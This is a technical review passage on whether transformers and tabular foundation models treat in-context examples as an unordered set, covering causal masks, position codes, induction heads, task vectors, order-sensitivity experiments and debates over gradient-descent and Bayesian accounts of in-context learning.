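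The problem arises because the row summary ignores too many reorderings. Column invariance only requires the same answer when we reorder the columns of the whole table. The row summary also ignores reorderings within a single row, such as changing 100 to 010 and leaving the other rows alone, and that changes the data. A rule can ignore the first kind of reordering without ignoring the second. For example, it could count how often each column agrees with the label and predict with the column that has the highest count. The first column agrees in all eight rows and the other two agree in four each, so the rule gets all eight predictions right. If we reorder the columns of the whole table, the counts are reordered in the same way and the predictions stay the same. The counts are sums over the rows, so the rule also pools its examples.

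TabICLv1 may fail to distinguish the three columns because it compresses each row before it uses the labels. Its column network can tell columns apart by their distributions of values, but here all three are half zeros and half ones. *TabK* (2026), a model that estimates the number of clusters in a table, identifies each column by its quantiles and then averages over the columns. This makes it invariant to row and column order. But columns with the same distribution get the same identity, so it could not distinguish these three either.

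Qu and colleagues added two defences to TabICLv2. The overlapping groups of columns break the symmetry directly. The model also adds label information to every cell of the examples before it compresses the rows, because two columns with similar distributions often relate differently to the label.

Biloš and colleagues tested such defences on a dataset about a balance scale, whose four columns all have the same five equally common values. Without its position codes, TabICLv1's accuracy fell from 0.987 to 0.493, close to the 0.46 from always guessing the most common class. TabICLv2 hardly changed when it lost only its codes, but removing its column groups as well cut its accuracy from 0.978 to 0.823, and from 0.990 to 0.485 on a similar synthetic dataset with 12 columns. TabPFNv2 held up better without its column codes and pairing, falling from 0.962 to 0.890 on the balance scale dataset and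 from 0.970 to 0.855 on the 12-column dataset.

Mitra has none of these column markers, yet it scored 0.961 on the balance scale. On the 12-column data, its two released versions scored 0.893 and 0.969. Biloš and colleagues suggest two reasons for these scores. First, Mitra never compresses a row into one vector, so attention across rows can still compare values within a single column. Second, the labels have their own token from the first layer, so attention across columns can relate each column to the label early. The counting rule above also requires both of these operations.

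Their direct test of this explanation is weak. Switching off attention across rows reduced Mitra's accuracy on the balance scale dataset from 0.954 to 0.080, but this attention is the only path from the examples to the query row, so without it the model cannot learn from the context. A better test would be to retrain Mitra with compressed rows or with later labels.

Biloš and colleagues recommend that future models be invariant to column order by construction, introduce the label token early and read predictions from the examples' labels. TabFM, which came out a few months later, still uses rotary codes along the columns and overlapping column groups. It outranks TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, but it differs from them in size and training data, so we cannot tell from the rankings whether column markers help.

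## Where does the symmetry break inside a language model?

Tabular models treat their examples as a set because their designers leave out the order of the rows. A language model gets its examples as text, in sequence. The prompt from the first section pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then ends with *chien*. To answer it, the model has to match each word with its translation, pass information between examples under a causal mask, compute attention scores that contain position codes, and combine the results at the last token. Each of these steps can make the answer depend on the order of the examples.

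### Pairing inputs with labels

In most of the theory, a single token holds both an example's input and its label, but in text an input such as *maison* and its label *house* are separate tokens. The model has to use position to join each label to its input, a step called binding. If it joins every pair in the same way, the examples can still form an unordered set afterwards, as in von Oswald and colleagues' experiment with alternating tokens.

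Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, work out how a linear attention model without a causal mask could do this. Their prompts alternate input and label tokens, each with a position code. They find weights for which the gradient of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. With these weights, the first layer joins each input to its label, and the later layers run GD++, the improved gradient descent from von Oswald and colleagues. The joining uses the same two-by-two matrix for every example, so shuffling whole examples only shuffles the joined tokens. Trained models learned weights that closely matched this pattern. Joining the tokens uses most of a layer. Models given separate tokens did worse than equally deep models given joined tokens, but better than joined-token models with one layer fewer.

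In language models, the best-known circuit for this kind of matching is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt is "Tim basketball, Ana tennis, Tim". The first head copies information from each token into the next one, so the token *basketball* also records that *Tim* came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, matches the final *Tim* against these records, attends to *basketball* and raises the probability of that word. A one-layer model cannot do this, because the first head must write the records before the second can use them.

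An idealised induction head still treats the pairs as a set. Moving "Ana tennis" to the front does not affect the match between *Tim* and *basketball*. If *Tim* appears once with *basketball* and once with *tennis*, the head gives both labels the same weight. The best predictor for a Markov chain pools pairs of adjacent letters in the same way.

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads in more than 50,000 tests. In-context learning improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. However, they measure in-context learning broadly, as the drop in loss between the 50th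 and the 500th token of any text, with or without labelled examples. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small models that have only attention layers, but for large models the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is correlational.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from larger models. Switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. This task is closer to repeating patterns than to translating a new word. A circuit that matches only identical tokens cannot translate *chien*, because the word does not appear earlier in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues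 propose that in large models the same heads also match similar tokens, but they could not prove this mechanism in general.

### One masked layer keeps the symmetry and a second breaks it

Ignoring position codes for now, suppose the model has joined each label to its input, so that every example is a single token again. In a single layer, the causal mask doesn't affect the prediction. The query input comes last, so it can attend to every example, and its attention weights depend only on what the examples contain. Shuffling the examples therefore leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

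The mask does affect the examples' own tokens. After one layer, the first example's token contains information about that example alone, the second example's token about the first two, and the third's about the first three. A second layer pools these unequal tokens, so the order starts to matter.

We can work this out for three examples $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and a query $z_4$. Let both layers use uniform attention, and leave out the residual path, which normally adds a layer's output to the token's old value. After the first layer, the four tokens are

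$$z_1, \quad \frac{z_1+z_2}{2}, \quad \frac{z_1+z_2+z_3}{3}, \quad \frac{z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4}{4}.$$

In the second layer, the last token takes the mean of these four. The first example occurs in all of them, so its final weight is

$$\frac{1}{4}\Big(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14\Big) \approx 0.52.$$

The second example is missing from the first token and gets a weight of 0.27. The third example gets 0.15, and the query gets 0.06.

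Let the tokens contain the labels 2, 4 and −2 from the first section, with a zero for the query, and then move the −2 to the front:

| Order of labels | One masked layer | Two masked layers | Two layers without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, −2 | 1 | 1.83 | 1 |
| −2, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |

The effect grows with depth. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the weights for long prompts and any number of layers $H$, again with uniform attention and no residual path. If $x$ is a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length, its influence on the last token is proportional to

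$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{x}\Big)^{H-1}.$$

With one layer, every position in the prompt has equal influence. With two layers, the first quarter of the prompt has 60% of the influence and the last quarter has 3%. With three layers, the shares are 84% and 0.3%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves the related result that masked attention's bias towards early positions grows with depth, whatever the tokens contain.

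Real transformers also have a residual path, which changes these weights considerably. If each layer in our case takes half of a token's new value from its old value and half from the masked average, the four weights become 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. The query now keeps much of its own content, and the three examples are closer to equal, although the first still counts most. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) analyses the mask, the residual path and position codes together. They shift influence toward different positions, and the combined profile is often U-shaped, with the least influence in the middle. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average mismatch between calculated and measured token influence was about 85% smaller when the calculation adapted the strength of the residual path than when it ignored the path or fixed its strength.

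A deep model with a causal mask can still be independent of the order of the examples. If the tokens in each example don't attend to those in other examples, every layer pools the same set of examples, which restores the symmetry. Fang and colleagues call this arrangement a bag of examples, but it prevents the model from using one example to interpret another. Panwar and colleagues trained masked transformers that came close to the Bayes predictor on regression, so training can at least largely remove the order bias on simple tasks.

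### Gradient descent under the mask

The causal mask affects the gradient descent construction from von Oswald and colleagues. In *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) put the same weights into two models. One, which they call a prefix model, lets all examples attend to one another, while the other has a causal mask.

The prefix model behaves like the original construction and, with a suitable step size, approaches the least-squares solution as layers are added. In the causal model, each position $j$ has its own version of the linear model's weights, and layer $l$ updates it by

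$$w_j^{(l)} = w_j^{(l-1)} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\big(y_i - x_i^\top w_i^{(l-1)}\big)\,x_i.$$

The sum stops at $j$, and the error on example $i$ comes from that position's own weights, which reflect only the examples up to $i$. More layers cannot repair this. Ding and colleagues prove that as the number of layers grows, the weights at successive positions approach

$$w_{j+1} = w_j + \frac{y_{j+1} - x_{j+1}^\top w_j}{\|x_{j+1}\|^2}\, x_{j+1}.$$

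This is online gradient descent. It takes the examples one at a time, corrects the whole error on each, and never goes back to earlier ones.

Take two examples of a function with true weights $(3, 1)$: the input $(1,0)$ with label 3 and the input $(1,1)$ with label 4. Least squares recovers the weights exactly. Online gradient descent starts from zero and gives a different result for each order:

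| Order of inputs | After the first example | After the second | Prediction for $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, then $(1,1)$ | $(3, 0)$ | $(3.5, 0.5)$ | 0.5 |
| $(1,1)$, then $(1,0)$ | $(2, 2)$ | $(3, 2)$ | 2 |

The right answer is 1. The final weights always fit the last example perfectly, which can worsen the fit to earlier ones. The steps also don't shrink as examples accumulate, so the method isn't guaranteed to reach the least-squares solution even on a very long prompt.

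Ding and colleagues ran both models on linear functions of 16 variables with 40 noiseless examples. The causal model's error on new inputs stayed above 0.1 however many layers it had, while the prefix model's error kept falling as layers were added. Even with infinitely many layers, the causal model would need more than 100 examples to bring its error below 0.01. It did even worse when the inputs were not centred on zero.

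This result applies to one set of weights, which von Oswald and colleagues designed for attention without a mask. A causal model with other weights can do better. For example, the ridge regression construction from Akyürek and colleagues also takes the examples one at a time, but its final answer does not depend on their order. Ding and colleagues therefore trained 24-layer softmax transformers with causal or prefix masks. On linear regression, the causal model's error was 0.016 and the prefix model's was 0.0025. On a three-class classification task, the causal model was wrong 32.1% of the time and the prefix model 27.6%. The trained causal model did much better than the constructed one, but the causal mask still made it less accurate.

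### Undoing a shuffle

A model could guarantee invariance by sorting its examples into a standard order before using them. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that a causal mask rules out even an easier version of this, in which an attention-only transformer receives a shuffled sequence with a description of the shuffle and must write the original sequence into its tokens. For any shuffle that moves at least one item, and any choice of weights, the transformer fails to restore some sequences, however many layers it has.

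A model with a causal mask cannot undo a shuffle in place, because that always means moving some item to an earlier position. If the original sequence is A, B and the shuffled one is B, A, the model has to put A back in the first position, but the token there cannot attend to the second, where A is now. Without the mask, two layers are enough. Two layers are also enough with the mask if blank tokens follow the input, because these can attend to the whole sequence and hold the sorted copy.

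The theorem does not cover multilayer perceptrons or realistic position codes. More importantly, it concerns rewriting a sequence in place, whereas in-context learning requires only one answer at the end. The single masked layer above also cannot sort its examples, yet its prediction does not depend on their order. The theorem therefore rules out only one way of achieving invariance.

### Scores that depend on place

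The single masked layer was invariant because its attention scores depended only on content. Position codes remove this property even from one layer. In the simplest type, the model adds a vector $p_i$ to whatever token is in slot $i$. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the attention score becomes

$$q^\top W_K (z_i + p_i) = q^\top W_K z_i + q^\top W_K p_i.$$

If we shuffle the examples, the first term moves with the example and the second stays with the slot, so the score changes unless training has made the second term equal for all slots. The code also enters the value vector, so the pooled content can change too.

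Rotary codes, which are common in language models, rotate the query vector and the keys by an angle that grows with position. The score then depends on the distance between two tokens. Suppose that the vectors have two entries, the query vector and a key point the same way before rotation, and the angle grows by 0.5 radians per token. The score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.88 at a distance of one token and 0.07 at a distance of three. Moving the whole prompt along changes nothing, because all distances stay the same, but exchanging two different examples can change the answer. (Real models rotate different pairs of entries at different speeds, so the score doesn't fall this steadily with distance.)

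A masked model still has some information about position without the codes. Suppose the first token is a special start marker and a head uses uniform attention. At position $j$, the marker gets weight $1/j$, so the head's output reveals $j$.

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, tested how position codes affect learned regression. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer like Garg and colleagues' on linear functions of ten inputs, with up to 50 examples per prompt. For comparison, they trained a Deep Sets network and a transformer with identical position codes. On inputs like those in training, all three came close to least squares.

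The models differed once Chen and colleagues changed the test data:

- On prompts of up to 100 examples, the standard transformer lost some accuracy and the Deep Sets network did not.
- When they moved the centre of the inputs from 0 to 2, the standard transformer stayed closer to least squares than the Deep Sets network did, though its advantage disappeared on longer prompts.
- When they moved the centre to 4, the Deep Sets network did better at every prompt length.

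The transformer with identical codes did better than both as the shift grew, and it also coped well with noisy labels.

Chen and colleagues take this as strong evidence that invariance matters for generalising to new data, but their own results complicate that reading. The Deep Sets network is exactly invariant and still failed at the smaller shift, so invariance was not sufficient. On longer prompts, identical codes also remove a separate problem, which is that codes beyond the training length are untrained. The best model was not fully invariant, because changing the codes leaves the causal mask in place.

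### How Gemma-2 combines its examples

The most direct evidence about how a language model combines the examples in its prompt comes from Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*. They studied Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model, on five tasks that it does well: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. To cut the connection from one part of the prompt to another, they replaced the keys and values that the second part receives from the first with ones from a prompt of random words. If the model still answered correctly, it didn't need that connection.

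They began with a circuit that matches the simplest pooling account. Information flows from each input to its own label, and from all the labels and the query input to the last token of the prompt. No example affects another, so the circuit treats the prompt as a bag of examples. The circuit alone reached at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three of the tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and on capitals.

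Adding connections between examples recovered most of the missing accuracy. For most tasks, each input or label only needed to receive information from the one just before it, but capitalisation needed connections from all earlier labels. With ten examples in the prompt, the extended circuits recovered at least 90% of the full accuracy, and did the same in versions of Gemma-2 with 9 and 27 billion weights. The examples exchange information mainly in the lower half of the network, and the last token collects it mainly in the middle and upper layers. Bakalova and colleagues call these two stages contextualisation and aggregation.

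Contextualisation makes the connections between examples asymmetric, because a causal mask lets information flow only from earlier examples to later ones. It is less clear whether this makes the answers depend on the order of the examples. On the capitals task, replacing the earlier countries with other countries did not reduce accuracy, and neither did replacing the earlier capitals with other cities. Accuracy fell only when the replacements were not countries or cities. The later examples therefore receive information about the type of input and output, which is much the same whichever example comes first.

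Order should matter more when some examples are ambiguous. Bakalova and colleagues used verbs such as *put*, whose past and present tenses look the same, so that an example could belong either to the past-tense task or to copying. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous, the full model was still right 95% of the time, but the circuit without contextualisation was right only 56% of the time, down from 93% on ordinary prompts. A much larger set of connections brought accuracy back to about 90%.

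The clear examples in a prompt evidently have to carry information about the ambiguous ones in order to override them. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the information from the clear examples with versions from prompts where every example was clear, and accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the information from the ambiguous examples with versions from prompts where every example was ambiguous, which suggests that the clear examples don't work by correcting the ambiguous ones. A clear example can carry information only about ambiguous examples that come before it, so putting all the clear examples first should reduce accuracy. This would be a good test of the account.

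The aggregation stage also differs from kernel smoothing and from an induction head, both of which give more weight to examples that resemble the query input. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or query vectors in this stage with those from other prompts for the same task. The replacement changed which examples resembled the query but had almost no effect on accuracy in any of the five tasks. The last token seems to collect evidence about the task from all the examples, regardless of the query. The result may not extend to tasks such as sentiment classification, where other researchers have argued that similar examples count for more.

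### Compressing the examples into one vector

If the last token collects information about the task, we may be able to extract it and use it without the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson tested this in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), using 18 simple tasks and seven language models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. They gave the model several examples and a dummy query, and saved an intermediate layer's vector at the final arrow. They then ran the model on a new query without examples and put the saved vector in the same place. This kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same model with neither examples nor vector reached only 10–20%.

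The saved vector, which Hendel and colleagues call a task vector, can override the examples. In one test, the prompt contained examples of finding the next letter of the alphabet, and they inserted the vector for changing a letter to upper case. The model changed the letter to upper case 77% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry this information. They recorded each head's average output over many prompts for a task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled labels, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they picked the ten heads with the largest effect, which attend mostly to the labels of the examples. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the function vector:

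$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$. On six tasks, adding this vector to GPT-J raised its accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled labels, and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. Todd and colleagues used only queries that the model could answer correctly with ten examples, so these figures are shares of what it could already do. In Gemma-2, Bakalova and colleagues found that heads of this kind do much of the work in the aggregation stage.

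A single vector cannot hold everything that the examples convey. Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector works like one artificial example, made by taking a weighted sum of the real ones. If the weights are $\beta_i$, the artificial example has input $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and label $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. One gradient step from zero on this example gives a linear map proportional to

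$$W = \bar y\, \bar x^\top.$$

Every output of this map is a multiple of $\bar y$. Suppose the task is a two-way exchange that turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. Then both must be multiples of $\bar y$, so $y$ is a multiple of $x$. Since exchanging twice must restore the original, $y$ can only be $x$ or $-x$. A vector of this kind can therefore copy or negate, but it cannot carry out any other two-way exchange.

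Dong and colleagues checked this prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. Task vectors changed lower case to upper case with an accuracy of 0.91 and upper case to lower case with 0.99. When the prompt mixed both directions and the model had to reverse the case of each letter, the task vector scored 0.55, whereas ordinary in-context learning scored 1.00. The vector still produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. Two-way translation failed in a similar way. Copying worked, as the theory predicts, and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues compare to negation, worked fairly well.

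The vector in the artificial example fails because it adds up the inputs and the labels separately, which loses some of the information about which label belonged to which input. Linear attention also pools the examples, but it multiplies each label by its own input before adding, so the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$ depends on how inputs and labels are paired.

### Are these summaries order-free?

Todd and colleagues average each function vector over many prompts, which removes almost all order effects. The vector is therefore not evidence that order has no effect on the heads' output within a single prompt. Hendel and colleagues take each task vector from a single prompt. These vectors formed a distinct cluster for each task when the examples and the dummy query varied, which shows that they are stable. But the clusters had some spread, and the comparison did not separate the effect of order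 from the effect of choosing different examples.

Dong and colleagues offer more direct evidence of order dependence. In their theory, training with a causal mask and randomly dropped tokens leads to weights $\beta_i$ that decline from the latest example to the earliest. When they changed one example at a time in a language model's prompt, changes to later examples likewise tended to move the task vector further. In the worked case above, by contrast, uniform attention favoured the earliest example. That case shows the mask's effect before training has shaped the attention weights, and learned weights can evidently reverse it.

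*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) distinguishes two things a summary might contain: the type of task, such as naming a person's sport, and the particular pairs in the prompt, such as Tim with basketball. To locate the task type, Kim copied the output of a late multilayer perceptron at the last token of one prompt into another prompt. Averaged over eight transformers, an output from the same type of task preserved all of the examples' effect, while one from a different type preserved about 1%. The task type therefore carries over between prompts with different examples, but this experiment does not isolate the effect of order.

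Kim could transfer the particular pairs less reliably, succeeding only 62% of the time and only by replacing the token's entire content at a given layer. In 72.7% of the failures, the model attended to a recent example instead of the right one. Whether the model retrieves a particular label can therefore depend on where its example appears in the prompt, and none of these experiments establishes that a summary of a single prompt is unaffected by the order of the examples.

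## How much does example order change what language models predict?

A causal mask and position codes let a language model's answer depend on the order of its examples, but they don't determine how much. In early measurements, the effect was very large. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took four examples from SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, and tried all 24 orders. Depending on the order, models' accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to around 90%.

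The experiments covered GPT-2 models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion. The largest model was much steadier on SST-2 than on Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective. Its accuracy averaged 93.9% on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across runs, and 71.2% on Subj, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. In the GPT-2 models, adding examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

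A good order for one model could be a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Most of the bad orders led the model to predict the same label for nearly every input. Correcting for that bias raised accuracy a lot, but it still varied widely between orders.

If a model pools its examples, each one should matter less as their number grows, and order effects should shrink. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested this by shuffling the same examples five times and measuring the spread in accuracy. On tasks without reasoning, the spread was small with many examples. On reasoning tasks, where each example includes a worked solution, the spread grew as examples were added, which simple pooling does not predict.

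*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling twelve examples leaves the average margin of the right answer unchanged. The heads that read the examples nevertheless attend more to late ones. Their attention scores are 0.5 to 0.85 higher for the last slot than for the first, which gives the last slot 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight, other things being equal. Other heads, which the paper calls brakes, offset this bias. The margin could still change a lot on individual prompts, since gains on some can cancel losses on others.

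### Two thousand inputs in chosen orders

The largest recent figures come from a different kind of task. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen language models 2,000 unlabelled inputs at a time, such as film reviews, and asked which of two labels was more common. The split was always 1,100 to 900. They arranged the same inputs in seven patterns, for example with all the inputs from the majority label first, last or in the middle.

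Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst pattern:

| Model | Average accuracy | Best-to-worst gap | Prompts without a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 40.0 points | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 46.7 points | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2% | 50.0 points | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.8% | 64.0 points | 40.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0% | 90.0 points | 2.2% |

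The accuracies exclude prompts for which the model gave no valid answer. Two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7, gave no valid answer on about nine prompts in ten, so their gaps are based on very few answers.

Most patterns had only 30 prompts per model, so chance alone would make the best and worst of seven patterns differ by roughly 20 points. The gaps are too large for chance to explain, but they come from extreme arrangements. A random shuffle would practically never put all 1,100 majority inputs first. The task also differs from few-shot prompting because it has no labelled examples or query input, and the model has to label 2,000 inputs itself and count the results.

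Many of the errors seem to come from not processing the whole set. Chen and colleagues examined 222 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive inputs from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. A model that counted only the first 200 inputs would always be right when the majority came first, always wrong when it came last, and right about 92% of the time when the order was random. Prompts that stressed processing every input or suggested counting in groups did not consistently improve results.

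### The claim of implicit fine-tuning

Order sensitivity became part of the argument about how in-context learning works because Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed, in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, that a pretrained language model learns in context by implicitly fine-tuning itself. (Fine-tuning means training a model's weights further on new examples.) In their account, gradient descent would act on the language model's own attention layers, whereas von Oswald and colleagues had in mind a small linear model implicit in the activations.

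The theoretical part starts by dropping the softmax. If $x_i$ are the tokens of the examples and $q$ is the query vector, attention to the examples then adds

$$\sum_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^\top q = \Delta W\, q.$$

A gradient step on a linear layer also changes its matrix by a sum of products, $\sum_i e_i x_i^\top$, where $e_i$ is the error signal for example $i$ times the step size. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret the value vectors $W_V x_i$ as gradients.

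The two sums have the same form, but the first has it for any matrix $W_V$, even a random one. Von Oswald and colleagues chose $W_V$ so that the value vectors were errors. The equation doesn't show that a language model's value vectors are errors too, so the argument depends on experiments.

Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification datasets. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt. In-context learning corrected 86% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger one.

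That overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds. On SST-2, the smaller model covered 91.8% of such queries, but with examples in the prompt it was right on 92.7% of all queries. An equally accurate method unrelated to fine-tuning could overlap with it about as much. Fine-tuning was right on only 73.9%, so the two procedures gave quite different results.

Another measure compares how each procedure changes the output of the attention layers. The cosine similarity between the changes (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.19 in one model and 0.23 in the other, compared with about zero for random changes.

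### The objection from order

Shen and colleagues object that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to reordering. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose in-context learning is equivalent to some training algorithm. Then a model with examples in its prompt always makes the same predictions as the model that the algorithm produces from those examples.
2. Reordering the examples must therefore change both sets of predictions by the same amount.
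3. Gradient descent on the average loss produces the same model for every order, so its predictions don't change.
4. A language model's predictions do change when its examples are reordered.
5. In-context learning in language models is therefore not equivalent to gradient descent on the average loss.

The argument is valid, and the measurements above support its fourth step, but its third step applies only to gradient descent on all the examples at once. Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning trains on one example at a time, so its result can also depend on order.

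Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news topics, in ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. In-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than gradient descent or two common variants of it, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. This is also evidence against the idea that in-context learning works like sequential fine-tuning, but it comes from particular settings and is not a proof.

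Reordering a prompt's examples also changed fewer of the ten most probable next tokens than switching from in-context learning to fine-tuning did. Part of that difference may come from overfitting, since the fine-tuning made 200 passes over at most eight examples. Fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy on AGNews with eight examples and 69% with 512.

The objection defeats the claim that in-context learning in any pretrained language model is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent. It does not affect von Oswald and colleagues' proof that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent, or the evidence that some small transformers trained on regression do so. A language model could also run an order-sensitive form of descent, such as the online version that Ding and colleagues derived for causal attention. Shen and colleagues also could not test every part of the network as a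 possible hidden model, and tried only the whole network and the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer.

They also object, less convincingly, that von Oswald and colleagues' construction would make more than 99.99% of the key matrix's entries zero in a model of LLaMA's size, while the real matrices have far fewer zeros. Rotating the coordinates in which a network stores its tokens fills such matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what they compute.

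### Similarity scores that need no learning

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reports a flaw in the similarity measure that Dai and colleagues used for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues rescale each output vector to length one before subtracting the original output, which can make unrelated changes look alike.

Suppose the original output is $z = (1, 0, 0)$, and one procedure adds $(0, \sqrt3, 0)$ while the other adds $(0, 0, \sqrt3)$. These changes are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity should be zero. After rescaling to length 1, the new outputs are about $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$. Subtracting $z$ leaves $(-0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0, 0.87)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.25. The similarity is above zero because rescaling shrinks the $z$ component of both outputs, so subtracting $z$ leaves the same $-0.5$ in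 each difference. If the added vectors were only as long as $z$, the similarity would still be about 0.15. Dai and colleagues' averages of 0.19 and 0.23 are in the same range.

When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average similarity in the 1.3-billion-weight model fell from 0.19 to 0.10. They then ran the same comparison on a model with random weights, which cannot learn in context. It scored 0.09 on SST-2, compared with 0.05 for the trained model. The random model matched or beat the trained one on four of five datasets, so most of what the measure detects is not a learned form of gradient descent.

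Deutch and colleagues also note that each layer receives information only from the layers below it during in-context learning, while in ordinary fine-tuning a layer's gradient also depends on the layers above it. They designed a variant that updates each layer using only its own prediction of the next token, which raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17. The score is still low, but in-context learning could be loosely related to some kind of descent.

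### The martingale test

The Bayesian account of in-context learning faces a similar problem, because the Bayes predictor for exchangeable examples ignores their order. Falck and colleagues test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. For every $k$, it requires

$$P(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n).$$

If a sequence is exchangeable, swapping two future items doesn't change its probability, so the forecast for the next item must equal the forecast for any later item, averaged over what might come in between.

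Take the coin from earlier, with three heads in four tosses and a Bayes prediction of 2/3 for the next toss. To forecast the toss after that, we consider both possible outcomes of the next one. Heads would raise the prediction to 5/7 and tails would lower it to 4/7, and the average is

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{4}{7} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Suppose a language model also starts with a 2/3 probability of heads, but moves to 0.8 after generating heads and to 0.6 after generating tails. Its average forecast for the later toss is about 0.73. Conditioning on data it generated itself has raised the model's probability of heads, an effect that Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

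The test is related to order sensitivity but does not measure it. The rule from the first section that moves a running value halfway towards each new outcome, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, passes the test even though its value depends on the order of the outcomes. From 0.5, it moves to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, so the average stays at 0.5, and the average is also unchanged from any other starting value. Conversely, the predictor from the first section that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and 0.9 on every later toss ignores order but fails the test. Failing does rule out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, which is the claim Falck and colleagues set out to test.

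The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. Each model received a series of coin tosses, Gaussian numbers or short patient records and continued it. Two statistics measured whether the average outcome drifted and whether the correlation between outcomes depended on how far apart they were. The results were compared with those from a Bayesian model generating data in the same way.

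With 50 observed coin tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 often did not. With 100 generated tosses, models left that range more often. On one set of Gaussian data, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictions in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records. In another test, the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with added data than a Bayesian model's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

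The failures on long series are the least informative because, as Falck and colleagues note, small errors accumulate as a model reads its own output. If each step had a 1% chance of going wrong, 22% of 25-step series would contain an error, compared with 63% of 100-step series. The failures on shorter Gaussian series and patient records are harder to explain this way. All the data were synthetic and simple, so we can't infer from the results how far models depart from Bayesian inference on ordinary language tasks.

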